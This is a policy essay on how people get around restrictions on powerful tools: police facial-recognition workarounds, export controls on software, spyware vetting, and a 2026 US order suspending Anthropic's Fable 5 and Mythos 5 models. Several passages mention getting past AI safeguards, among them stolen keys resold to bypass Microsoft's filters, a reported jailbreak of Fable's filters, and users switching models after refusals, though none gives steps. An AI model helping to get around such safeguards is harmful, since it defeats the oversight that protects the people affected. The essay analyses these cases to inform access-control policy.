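In *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A.* (Morales, 2025), a criminal court judge described how a detective got a wider search anyway. A man had sworn that someone hit him with a hard object on 20 April 2024. The police had a still image of a suspect, but their own software found no match, so they posted wanted notices online. On 3 June a fire marshal emailed the detective to say he had run the notice "through our facial" and found a 2022 graduate of a high school in Ossining, New York. The Fire Department had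 a licence for Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the web. The match came from the school's graduation pictures.

The marshal sent more links and offered to get a driver's licence photograph if the detective could find a name. A minute later the detective replied with a name, a date of birth and a licence number. The exchange took just over two hours. The police would have needed a court order or subpoena to get the licence photograph, but the marshal had access to the database and sent it to them. The police then digitally altered the length of the neck and put the picture in a photo line-up, and the complainant picked out the defendant. Prosecutors had no other evidence connecting the defendant to the incident.

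Morales found that these steps clearly broke NYPD policy and that the detective had tacitly approved them. Fire marshals in New York have police powers, and Morales ruled that this one had used them. That made the prosecutors responsible for giving his records to the defence. The prosecutors didn't learn of his role until the defence asked, although the detective had the emails all along. The Fire Department took nearly five months to answer a subpoena signed by the judge. It then sent seven pages showing 24 matching photographs and didn't explain how those 24 had been picked from hundreds of results.

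Judge Morales dismissed the case in June 2025 because the prosecutors took too long to be ready for trial. The law allowed them 183 days, and Morales counted 187. The failure to disclose the Fire Department records was one of several disclosure failures that led to the dismissal. Morales did not exclude the match from evidence or punish anybody for making it, so better-organised prosecutors might have gone to trial with the same match. The Legal Aid Society, which had represented the defendant, sued the Fire Department for its records in July 2025, as it announced in *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*.

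### A second route inside the same department

In August 2025 the society also complained to the NYPD's inspector general about a workaround within the department. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) describes a detective who sent the Facial Identification Section a video of a man suspected of public lewdness. The section found no match. A few hours later the detective uploaded a possible match that she attributed to the section, but department records showed that it came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division.

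That match led to the arrest of Trevis Williams. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* puts Williams at 6 feet 2 inches and the man police wanted at 5 feet 6. Police held Williams for two days, and the case later collapsed.

Legal Aid did not know how the second unit had found a match when the first could not, but it had reason to believe that the second unit sometimes searched photographs held by a regional drug-enforcement programme. A larger collection holds more innocent lookalikes, but asking again after every failed search would raise the risk of a wrong match even if both collections were the same size. If, to use invented numbers, the right person is in neither collection and each unit has a 5% chance of offering a wrong match, a detective who asks the second unit whenever the first finds nothing will get a wrong match almost 10% of the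 time.

According to The Chief, the inspector general's November 2026 report found that the NYPD largely complied with the city law on publishing its surveillance policies, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites figures from the news site Patch. The Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Many of the searches may have been for the division's own investigations, so the total doesn't measure how often people went around the unit, though it does suggest that the second route was used often.

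The NYPD had revised its rules in February, before that report came out. The revised version, *Facial Recognition* (2026), keeps the ban on searching outside the arrest and parole photographs. The 2023 version let any one of three senior officials approve an exception, but the new wording joins the three with "and", which seems to require approval from all of them. A colleague and a supervisor must review each possible match before the detective receives it.

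Staff must also document any request from another agency for the NYPD to run a search. But the policy has no similar rule for a match that another agency gives an NYPD detective, as the fire marshal did. Morales had already treated the older ban as covering that case. An explicit rule would still help, because a detective could otherwise claim that the ban applies only to searches the police run.

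### Asking the next town

Some American cities have banned police use of facial recognition, and officers there have asked other agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco passed its ban in 2019. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that the city's police had since asked outside agencies for at least five searches. Some requests went to police in neighbouring Daly City and others to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves many forces. None of the five searches produced a match.

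The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* describes a 2020 case in which the regional centre did supply a name. San Francisco police had sent other agencies a photograph of someone suspected of firing a gun, and the centre identified the person with its own software. Its director said the city's ban did not apply to the centre, which ran a face search whenever it received a request to identify someone. The police said several officers had already recognised the suspect. They also said they would not be able to use such identifications in future.

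Police in Austin, Texas, made at least 13 requests for facial recognition searches to police in Leander, a nearby suburb, and some of the searches led to arrests. Austin officers emailed a Leander officer who had access to Clearview, and he emailed most of the results back. Clearview forbade customers to share their accounts, but he shared only the results. Austin's own rules were harder to get around, at least on paper, because they also barred city employees, with certain exceptions, from using information obtained through facial recognition.

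The people involved seem to have faced few consequences. A San Francisco police spokesman told the Post that the requests had broken the city's ordinance, but the city took no action against the department. Austin's council said it had not known about the complaint, and the city began to investigate.

Elsewhere, the neighbour's help may be legal. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials acknowledged that police could still get information from outside searches. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, exempts technology that another government body operates. Some officials want such exceptions. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the governor of Massachusetts argued that police needed facial recognition for cases like that. Such an exception is better than a secret favour if the police must record each use, because the public can then see how often they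 rely on it.

### How the same thing could happen with an AI model

The officers in these cases knew somebody who worked under looser rules, the two agencies shared no record of what they had done, and nobody had much reason to fear a penalty. The regional hospital's engineer could find herself in the same position if a specialist unit told her to wait five weeks for a penetration test and a friend at a testing firm with Anthropic's Red Team Access offered to run it that evening.

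The favour would look like ordinary work in the firm's account, and the unit's files would show that the hospital had withdrawn its request. Nobody independent would have confirmed who controls the server or which equipment the test must avoid, even if the friend is very good at the job and the test prevents an attack. The hospital might also receive a working exploit by email. Anthropic couldn't enforce its rule on serving clients unless it noticed the favour.

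A unit's own statistics would not show how often refused clients get the work done elsewhere. If the unit refuses 20 requests in 1,000 and ten of the refused clients go elsewhere, it will report a refusal rate of 2%, although half its refusals did not prevent the work. Those ten requests may also be the ones it was most important to refuse.

### Phone kiosks in British police stations

British police forces tried to reduce the need for favours by giving investigators a simpler tool, the kiosk. This is a self-service machine, often in a police station, that reads or copies the contents of a phone. London's Metropolitan Police began installing kiosks in 2012 so that trained officers could examine a suspect's phone straight away instead of waiting weeks for a laboratory. Other forces adopted them too.

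A 2015 audit in North Yorkshire found that officers had carried out examinations without authorisation in half of the cases sampled. Poor training had led to practices that undermined prosecutions for serious crimes, including murder and sexual offences. The audit also found that officers had left data unencrypted and lost files. The force was trying to avoid a slow laboratory, but it also bypassed some of the laboratory's checks.

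In 2020, Police Scotland began using 41 kiosks for the narrower purpose of letting officers look through a phone, without keeping a copy of the data, to decide whether the phone was worth sending to a specialist. This can shorten the specialists' queue by removing phones that hold nothing relevant. A committee of the Scottish Parliament criticised the force for starting earlier trials in Edinburgh and Stirling without first assessing the effects on privacy and human rights.

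With a kiosk, police can examine a single phone in minutes or hours instead of waiting weeks. Police in England and Wales still had a backlog of more than 25,000 devices in 2022, ten years after the first London kiosks. We can't tell from the backlog how much the kiosks helped, because it might have been larger without them, and phones hold far more data than they did in 2012.

An AI unit could offer something similar for routine work, such as a scanner that reports bad settings but can't write exploits. The hospital's engineer could then check her login server at once and save the unit's time for harder questions. North Yorkshire's experience is a good reason to make the software require proof of authorisation before it starts, because busy people will skip the form if the software works without it.

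### Shared, resold and less restricted models

AI users already get around limits on access, though the known cases involve mixed motives. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but by early 2023 people there were selling ready-made accounts online, along with foreign phone numbers for registering new ones. Most buyers probably wanted an ordinary chatbot. Bloomberg reported that the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had not used it for attacks.

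Resellers can also serve people with worse intentions. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen access keys to enter its hosted AI services, bypassing the safeguards, and selling access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The accounts belonged to paying customers, so checking those customers' identities would not have shown who was typing the prompts.

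Security staff have the simpler option of using another model. WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of open-weight models first released in 2023, was built for security work, including attacks on systems that a tester has permission to probe. Its makers evidently expected professionals to want a model that refused less, but its release doesn't show how many of them switched to it after a better model refused their requests.

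Switching can be easy, since many other models could produce the exploit demonstration that led to Fable 5's suspension. An engineer whose question Fable blocks can open a rival's model in another window, often without breaking any rule. If the rival has the same ability, the filter has prevented very little. Switching can still do some harm if she pastes the hospital's logs into a service nobody at the hospital has checked. Running an open-weight model on her own machine would avoid that risk, but then no developer could watch for misuse.

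For something only Mythos can do, she would need help from somebody with access, such as her friend at the testing firm. How often she needs that help depends on how quickly other developers catch up. A developer could learn a good deal by asking a sample of refused applicants what they did next. Some would lie, but people who used another company's public model would have little reason to.

### Making favours visible and costly

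A tool's logs can reveal a favour that neither side reports. Flock Safety, an American company that runs a network of licence-plate cameras, has officers enter a reason when they search it. In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search records and found more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal immigration officers or for reasons that appeared to concern immigration. The federal immigration agency had no contract with Flock at the time. The arrangement was much like Austin's with Leander, but outsiders could find it in a log without first obtaining the officers' emails.

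However, logging did not stop people from misusing the system. In August 2026, *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (Stoddard, 2026) reported that the company was changing its platform to address documented abuses by some police. A month later, the headline of News Facts Network's *NYPD Searched Flock Database 1,710 Times Without Contract* (2026) described another case of searching without a contract. Officers can also type a reason as vague as "investigation".

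Besides asking for a reason, an AI developer's software could require the client's name and an authorisation number before a model attacked a system, and check both against a register shared by every firm and unit with access. A tester doing a favour would then have to get the hospital to register, which would create a record, or enter a false number, which the software would reject. The register would need strong protection because it would list who was testing what.

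Excluding the results in court is a less certain remedy. American courts have excluded illegally obtained evidence for decades, but researchers still disagree about how much this deters police. A judge never sees a bad search that leads to no charges, and a detective may care more about making an arrest than about the trial. The New York dismissal gives prosecutors a good reason to ask early where a suspect's name came from, but it gives the fire marshal much less reason to stop searching.

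The nearest equivalent for the hospital would be an insurer or regulator that gives no credit for a test without a valid authorisation number. The hospital should still repair any flaw the test finds, because leaving it open would hurt the patients.

Faster service removes one motive for a workaround, as the kiosks did for some investigators. It would not have satisfied the New York detective, who had already received an answer and benefited from a search of more photographs. The NYPD's policy also allowed such a search with a senior official's approval, but nothing in the emails suggests that anyone asked for it. The marshal's help was quick and apparently carried no risk, so an official exception would have had to be very easy to get to compete with it.

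The person who lends the capability is probably the easiest to deter, because they have something to lose. Clearview could have closed Leander's account, and Anthropic could suspend the testing firm. If the firm could lose its access over one unrecorded favour, the engineer's friend would have a strong reason to refuse. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, perhaps allowing the firm to help first and register the job within a day. Otherwise it would also stop a neighbour from helping a hospital with an intruder already in its network.

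## What export controls on software have done

Anthropic runs the model, so it can suspend a testing firm that breaks Anthropic's rules. Governments have tried to control who uses software for much longer, mainly through export law. Their controls have usually applied to programs that people run on their own machines.

Under export licensing, a government lists goods and technologies that could help a foreign army or weapons programme. Anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad must apply for a licence, naming the recipient and what the recipient will do with the item (the end use). Officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. For software, an email or a download can count as sending.

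American export controls also apply inside the country. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A German engineer in Ohio may need a licence to read a file that her American colleague can read without one, because she could take the knowledge home. Permanent residents normally count as Americans for this purpose, and the rules generally don't cover published material.

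### MCNP and the centre at Oak Ridge

MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactors, radiation shields and medical treatments, but it could also help someone who wants to make material for a weapon. Its only distributor is the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

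Applicants register through their employer or university and declare every citizenship they hold. RSICC then asks them to describe in detail, in the first person, what they will do with the code and on what kind of facility. The centre also checks the employer against the government's list of banned parties. Citizens of approved countries can normally get a copy. Others may get restricted access or use of a secure cloud server, if officials approve their case.

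The licence covers one person, one version of the code, one employer and one purpose. A user who changes jobs must apply again and prove that the old copy is gone, if necessary with photographs of the broken DVDs. Staff who maintain a shared server need licences for the same version even if they never run the code, and the server's operator must send the centre a list of users every year.

RSICC handles requests in the order they arrive and warns that a vague statement of use may delay the decision. Its guidance gives no typical waiting time. Most customers pay $940, or $1,182 if they need a more extensive review, while nuclear engineering departments at American universities pay nothing. Cloud users pay $1,750. According to FedScoop, the programs on the cloud server won't run on any other computer, and the centre can trace people who try to get in.

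Despite all this paperwork, the code still reaches a large profession. Valentine (2024), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, counted more than 28,000 copies of MCNP distributed since 2010, including about 3,000 in the 2024 financial year. An earlier paper from the centre, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), put the share going to foreign organisations at over 27%. Federal investigators, including the FBI, have also used the centre's records in several inquiries into its customers.

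These figures show that a government can check thousands of people a year when nearly all of them have an employer, a recognisable specialism and time to plan. They don't count the people who gave up or never applied, or record whether approved users passed copies to others.

A researcher who can't get MCNP can download OpenMC, a free program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that does much of the same work. OpenMC's developers don't name export control among their reasons for writing it, so it isn't a clear case of a restriction prompting a workaround. Romano and Forget, in *The OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code*, wanted a code that was fast, freely available, easy to extend for research and written in a modern language, and "freely available" may partly refer to the limits on MCNP. Romano, Horelik and colleagues (2014), in *OpenMC*, traced the program to a project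 on methods for future supercomputers. Forget (2017), in *An Open-source Monte Carlo code for neutron criticality simulations*, said it began as part of a doctoral thesis on the same problem.

Some later users of OpenMC do mention export controls. *PyNMC* (2026), which describes a tool for simulating measurements of nuclear material, lists freedom from "licensing and export-control barriers" among OpenMC's advantages over a specialised relative of MCNP. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) says only that the licence limits that relative's availability in some settings. The controls seem to have given people a reason to choose OpenMC once it existed, but there is little sign that they led anyone to write it.

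### Encryption in the 1990s

The encryption controls had to cover far more widely used software. In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so companies could easily export mass-market products only if their keys were short, typically 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, which is infeasible. Netscape made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. By early 1997, a Berkeley student had found a 40-bit key in three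 and a half hours.

Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into computers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

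By then the controls had few defenders outside the security agencies. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect card numbers. More than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had also persuaded a federal appeals panel that the licensing scheme violated freedom of speech, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

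These controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary foreign products for several years, as the intelligence agencies wanted. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, is therefore a little too harsh in counting them among the government's generally failed attempts to limit software exports. But the controls also weakened the public's security, and continued to do so after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which engineers had never removed.

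A hosted AI model is easier to control than PGP because users never receive a copy. The encryption case is therefore a better guide to what may happen with open-weight models, or with capabilities that foreign developers can build themselves, than to what may happen with hosted ones.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The next attempt, to control hacking tools, was meant to protect people from governments. Journalists and activists had found European surveillance software on the devices of dissidents in the Middle East and elsewhere. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export lists, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to its list. The term covers programs that evade or defeat a device's protections to take data from it or change how it runs.

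The drafters tried to spare ordinary research by controlling the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself. Controlling the software itself would have made criminals of people whose infected laptops crossed a border. But "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher who explains to a foreign software maker exactly how an exploit gets past its defences may be exporting controlled technology. Explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same American office may be a deemed export.

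The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, with a policy of normally refusing licences for products that included undisclosed flaws. The proposal drew more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Security companies pointed out that their staff share attack details across borders every day and sometimes have only hours to respond. That September, HP withdrew as a sponsor of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that the makers can fix them, citing the difficulty of handling the licences in time.

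The department withdrew its draft to rewrite it, and the United States added security specialists to its negotiating team and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them. The final American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It allows most exports of these tools without a licence, but still restricts exports to many foreign government customers and exports by anyone who has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

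In the regional hospital's case, the exemption would cover the most important exchange, in which a specialist unit describes the flaw in the login server to the foreign manufacturer that has to repair it. It would not cover sending the manufacturer a general tool for breaking into servers. The negotiators distinguished a finding from the capability that produced it, much as supporters of intermediaries want to do.

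The controls were less effective at restraining the companies that had prompted them. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware firm, a general licence to sell to dozens of countries. In July 2015, an intruder published the firm's internal files, which documented business with governments including those of Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy revoked the general licence the following year. A company with a licence and legal advice could sell openly, even though honest researchers had worried about violating the controls by accident.

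### Spyware sold to vetted governments

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone and read its messages, often without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells only to government agencies that it has vetted, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must also license each export. Customers that pass both checks get direct access to Pegasus.

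Many governments, including democracies, have misused the Pegasus spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus attacks on a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates in 2016, and later on Mexican journalists and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. WhatsApp said attackers had used Pegasus to target about 1,400 people in 2019, including at least 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society. Citizen Lab also identified dozens of Catalan politicians and activists as targets, and a Polish minister reported in 2024 that the previous government had used Pegasus on 578 people, though some of those cases may have been proper investigations.

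NSO's checks had some effect. In its 2021 transparency report, the company said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales because of human rights concerns and had cut off five customers since 2016. According to later filings in WhatsApp's lawsuit, it had cut off ten. But most of this enforcement came after the harm, sometimes after journalists or researchers had found it. NSO said it couldn't see whom its customers were targeting. To investigate a complaint, it said, it had to ask the customer for its logs, and a government that is spying on its opponents has good reason to delay handing them over.

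Public exposure led to stronger measures. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for such exports from 102 to 37. WhatsApp won its case against NSO, and in 2025 a judge ordered the company to stop targeting WhatsApp users.

Paragon, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as a more careful seller. It said it supplied its spyware, Graphite, only to selected democracies and forbade them to target journalists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, including Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site. Paragon said it ended its contracts with Italy after the authorities declined its offer to help find out whether they had spied on Cancellato. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored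 some activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato.

Choosing better customers may have reduced the abuse, but Paragon couldn't tell from a customer's identity whether a particular target was a suspect or a critic. Checking each target would require someone outside the agency to read the request and the warrant, as British judges do for hacking by the police. An AI developer is better placed than a spyware maker to check, because it can normally read its customers' requests without needing their permission.

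### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide, including inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter explicitly mentioned deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

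Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order. The company could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

The government's legal reason was the risk of diversion. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick saw an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable's filters. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Amazon had raised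 the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand. A normal licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a private letter telling one company that it needs a licence doesn't have to.

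Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence was thin and the response out of proportion. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said no leading developer could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

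More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Girnus was less sympathetic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found it cartoonish to bar Britons from the models while favouring sales of advanced AI chips to China. The order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration over military use of the company's models, and some observers saw it as punishment. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it was, and a real security concern and a bad relationship could both have contributed.

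The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the department had exceeded its powers.

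### An older model stays on

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, the model that Project Glasswing's members had used since April. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of the roughly 200 members could still use it. Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that it still had access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learnt that it had no access.

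For two weeks, the public couldn't use a heavily filtered model while some companies kept using an earlier one with far fewer restrictions. The difference could reasonably be justified because the companies were vetted and the public wasn't, but the order didn't include that justification. Members were also unsure at first which models it covered. A control that lists products by name can easily leave out a similar product with the same capability.

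Access to the two named models came back in stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public | US organisations on the list, with talks continuing about other partners |

The list of 26 June contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick's second letter also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

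On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the reported technique, and said government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter can't fully explain the reversal. The promises of cooperation probably mattered at least as much.

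Baran (2026) notes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Foreign customers have even less protection, and some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. In practice, this puts considerable pressure on developers to take part.

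### Checking nationality at scale

The shutdown shows that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in 90 minutes, though people sometimes take it as proof that no AI company can check them at all. With several months' notice, a company could ask every user for a passport, and the cost might be manageable. RSICC charges an extra $242 for its more extensive review. If checking one chatbot user cost a hundredth of that, checking 100 million would cost $242 million, which a company worth nearly a trillion dollars could afford.

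The checks would still produce many errors. Around half of Americans have no passport, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. A network address shows at best a user's location, which the user can disguise. Export rules normally exempt permanent residents, so the company would need immigration records as well. If, to use invented numbers, 50 million foreigners tried to sign up and the check wrongly passed 1% of them, the company would have made 500,000 unlicensed exports. To avoid penalties, it would probably block anyone whose papers were unclear, including many Americans.

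Most business use also doesn't begin with a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool, automated agent and customer service that sends requests to the models. A bank may have one account that serves programmers in New York, contractors in India and a chatbot open to the public. Anthropic sees only that the requests come from the bank, and only the bank could find out who is behind each one. AI developers would have trouble with their own staff too. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that so many foreigners work at the leading American laboratories that a general rule of this kind could make it unprofitable, or even illegal, to develop such models there.

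The government's own solution on 26 June was to stop checking individuals. Once it had approved an organisation, that organisation's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence. This is far easier to enforce, because officials judge about a hundred organisations instead of millions of people, and each organisation already knows whom it employs. It is also much closer to what the verification programmes do and, like them, relies on the organisation to control its own staff.

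A specialist intermediary would make nationality even easier to check. Officials could check 30 operators' identity documents in a day, and a foreign hospital's engineer would never use the model. The intermediary would need a clear rule that sending the engineer a report is not an export of the capability, or every foreign client would need a licence. The Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure is a good starting point, but the members took four years to agree on it.

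Even a perfect nationality check would be a poor test of intent. It would have let in an American extortionist and kept out the British and Canadian defenders who lost access in June. It might have stopped a foreign spy who signed up under a real name, but probably not one who used an American front company or a stolen access key. RSICC asks applicants about their citizenship, but it also asks what they will use the code for and ends the licence when that use changes.

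## How long a restriction lasts once others can build the capability

A nationality check, a vetting programme or a specialist unit restricts access only to the source it guards. The MCNP licence, for example, does not restrict people who use OpenMC. If only one model can write a certain exploit, an extortionist has to deceive, bribe or steal from its operators. Once a published model can write it too, the extortionist can run that model at home, while the hospital still has to wait five weeks for its test.

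The value of an intermediary therefore depends on how long it takes for equally capable models to appear, and on how much defenders repair before then. A simple formula relates the two:

flaws left = N × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws and has a six-month lead. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 125 are left when the lead ends. If repairing half takes them a year, about 707 are left. Doubling the lead in the slower case would reduce that to 500, and so would halving the repair time. Defenders can usually do more about the repair time, because the lead depends on what other developers do.

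The formula slightly overstates the benefit of long leads. It assumes that all flaws are equally hard to fix, but people tend to fix the easy ones first.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Custody can last for decades when a second source is very hard to make. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or gave them up. Since 1984 only one American and one Russian laboratory have had permission to keep it. Today these are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and Vector in Siberia.

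Both laboratories need WHO's approval for research on live smallpox virus. A WHO advisory committee set up in 1999 reviews each proposal to judge whether the work is essential for public health, for example to test a drug or a vaccine. WHO also inspects both sites, normally every two years. Its rules bar all other laboratories from holding more than a fifth of the virus's genome, and bar anyone from making the virus from scratch. A company that needs to test a drug on the live virus has to work with one of these two laboratories, which therefore act much like specialist intermediaries.

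The inventory was incomplete, though. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room on a US government research campus near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. Thirty years of inspections at the official sites could not have found these vials because they were stored elsewhere.

News spread in 2017 that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believed had died out in nature, and it isn't known to be dangerous to people. The company that paid for the work wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics thought the vaccine was a poor reason to demonstrate the method, and some objected to the journal *PLOS ONE* publishing the work in January 2018. Evans replied that the result was predictable after the synthetic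 poliovirus of 2002.

The two laboratories had done nothing wrong, but their monopoly had weakened because others had learned to make long pieces of DNA cheaply. An AI intermediary could likewise follow every rule and still lose its purpose if someone else released a model with the same capability.

Regulators responded slowly, mostly by controlling the new route. The WHO already banned the synthesis of smallpox virus, but nobody set up a similar custody system for horsepox. In 2023 the US health department widened its guidance on DNA orders to cover shorter sequences and the makers of benchtop machines. The White House policy of November 2026 then required federally funded researchers to use approved suppliers. Horsepox was only one reason for these changes, but they put checks on the suppliers that anyone trying to make a virus now has to go to.

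Defenders had also used the time to prepare. Before the horsepox work, the United States had stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and in 2018 the FDA approved the first drug against the disease. The virus is therefore a less attractive weapon than it was in 1984, even though it has become easier to make.

### AlphaFold 3's six months

A restriction on a biological AI model lasted much less time. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and some drugs. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that allowed a small number of predictions a day, banned commercial use and did not accept most drug molecules.

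Hundreds of scientists signed a protest letter to *Nature* within days of the AlphaFold 3 paper's publication, complaining that they couldn't check or build on the work. DeepMind quickly promised to release the code for academic use within six months. Other groups had already started to copy the model.

| Date in 2024 | What became available | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu, for non-commercial use | Under 4 months |
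| 9 September | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | 4 months |
| 11 November | AlphaFold 3's own code, with trained parameters for academics who applied | 6 months |
| 17 November | Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, free for any use | 6 months |

Others published models similar to AlphaFold 3 about four months after DeepMind restricted access to it. After a little over six months, anyone, including a drug company, could use such a model without conditions. DeepMind's own release did not shorten this period by much, since Boltz-1 appeared six days later.

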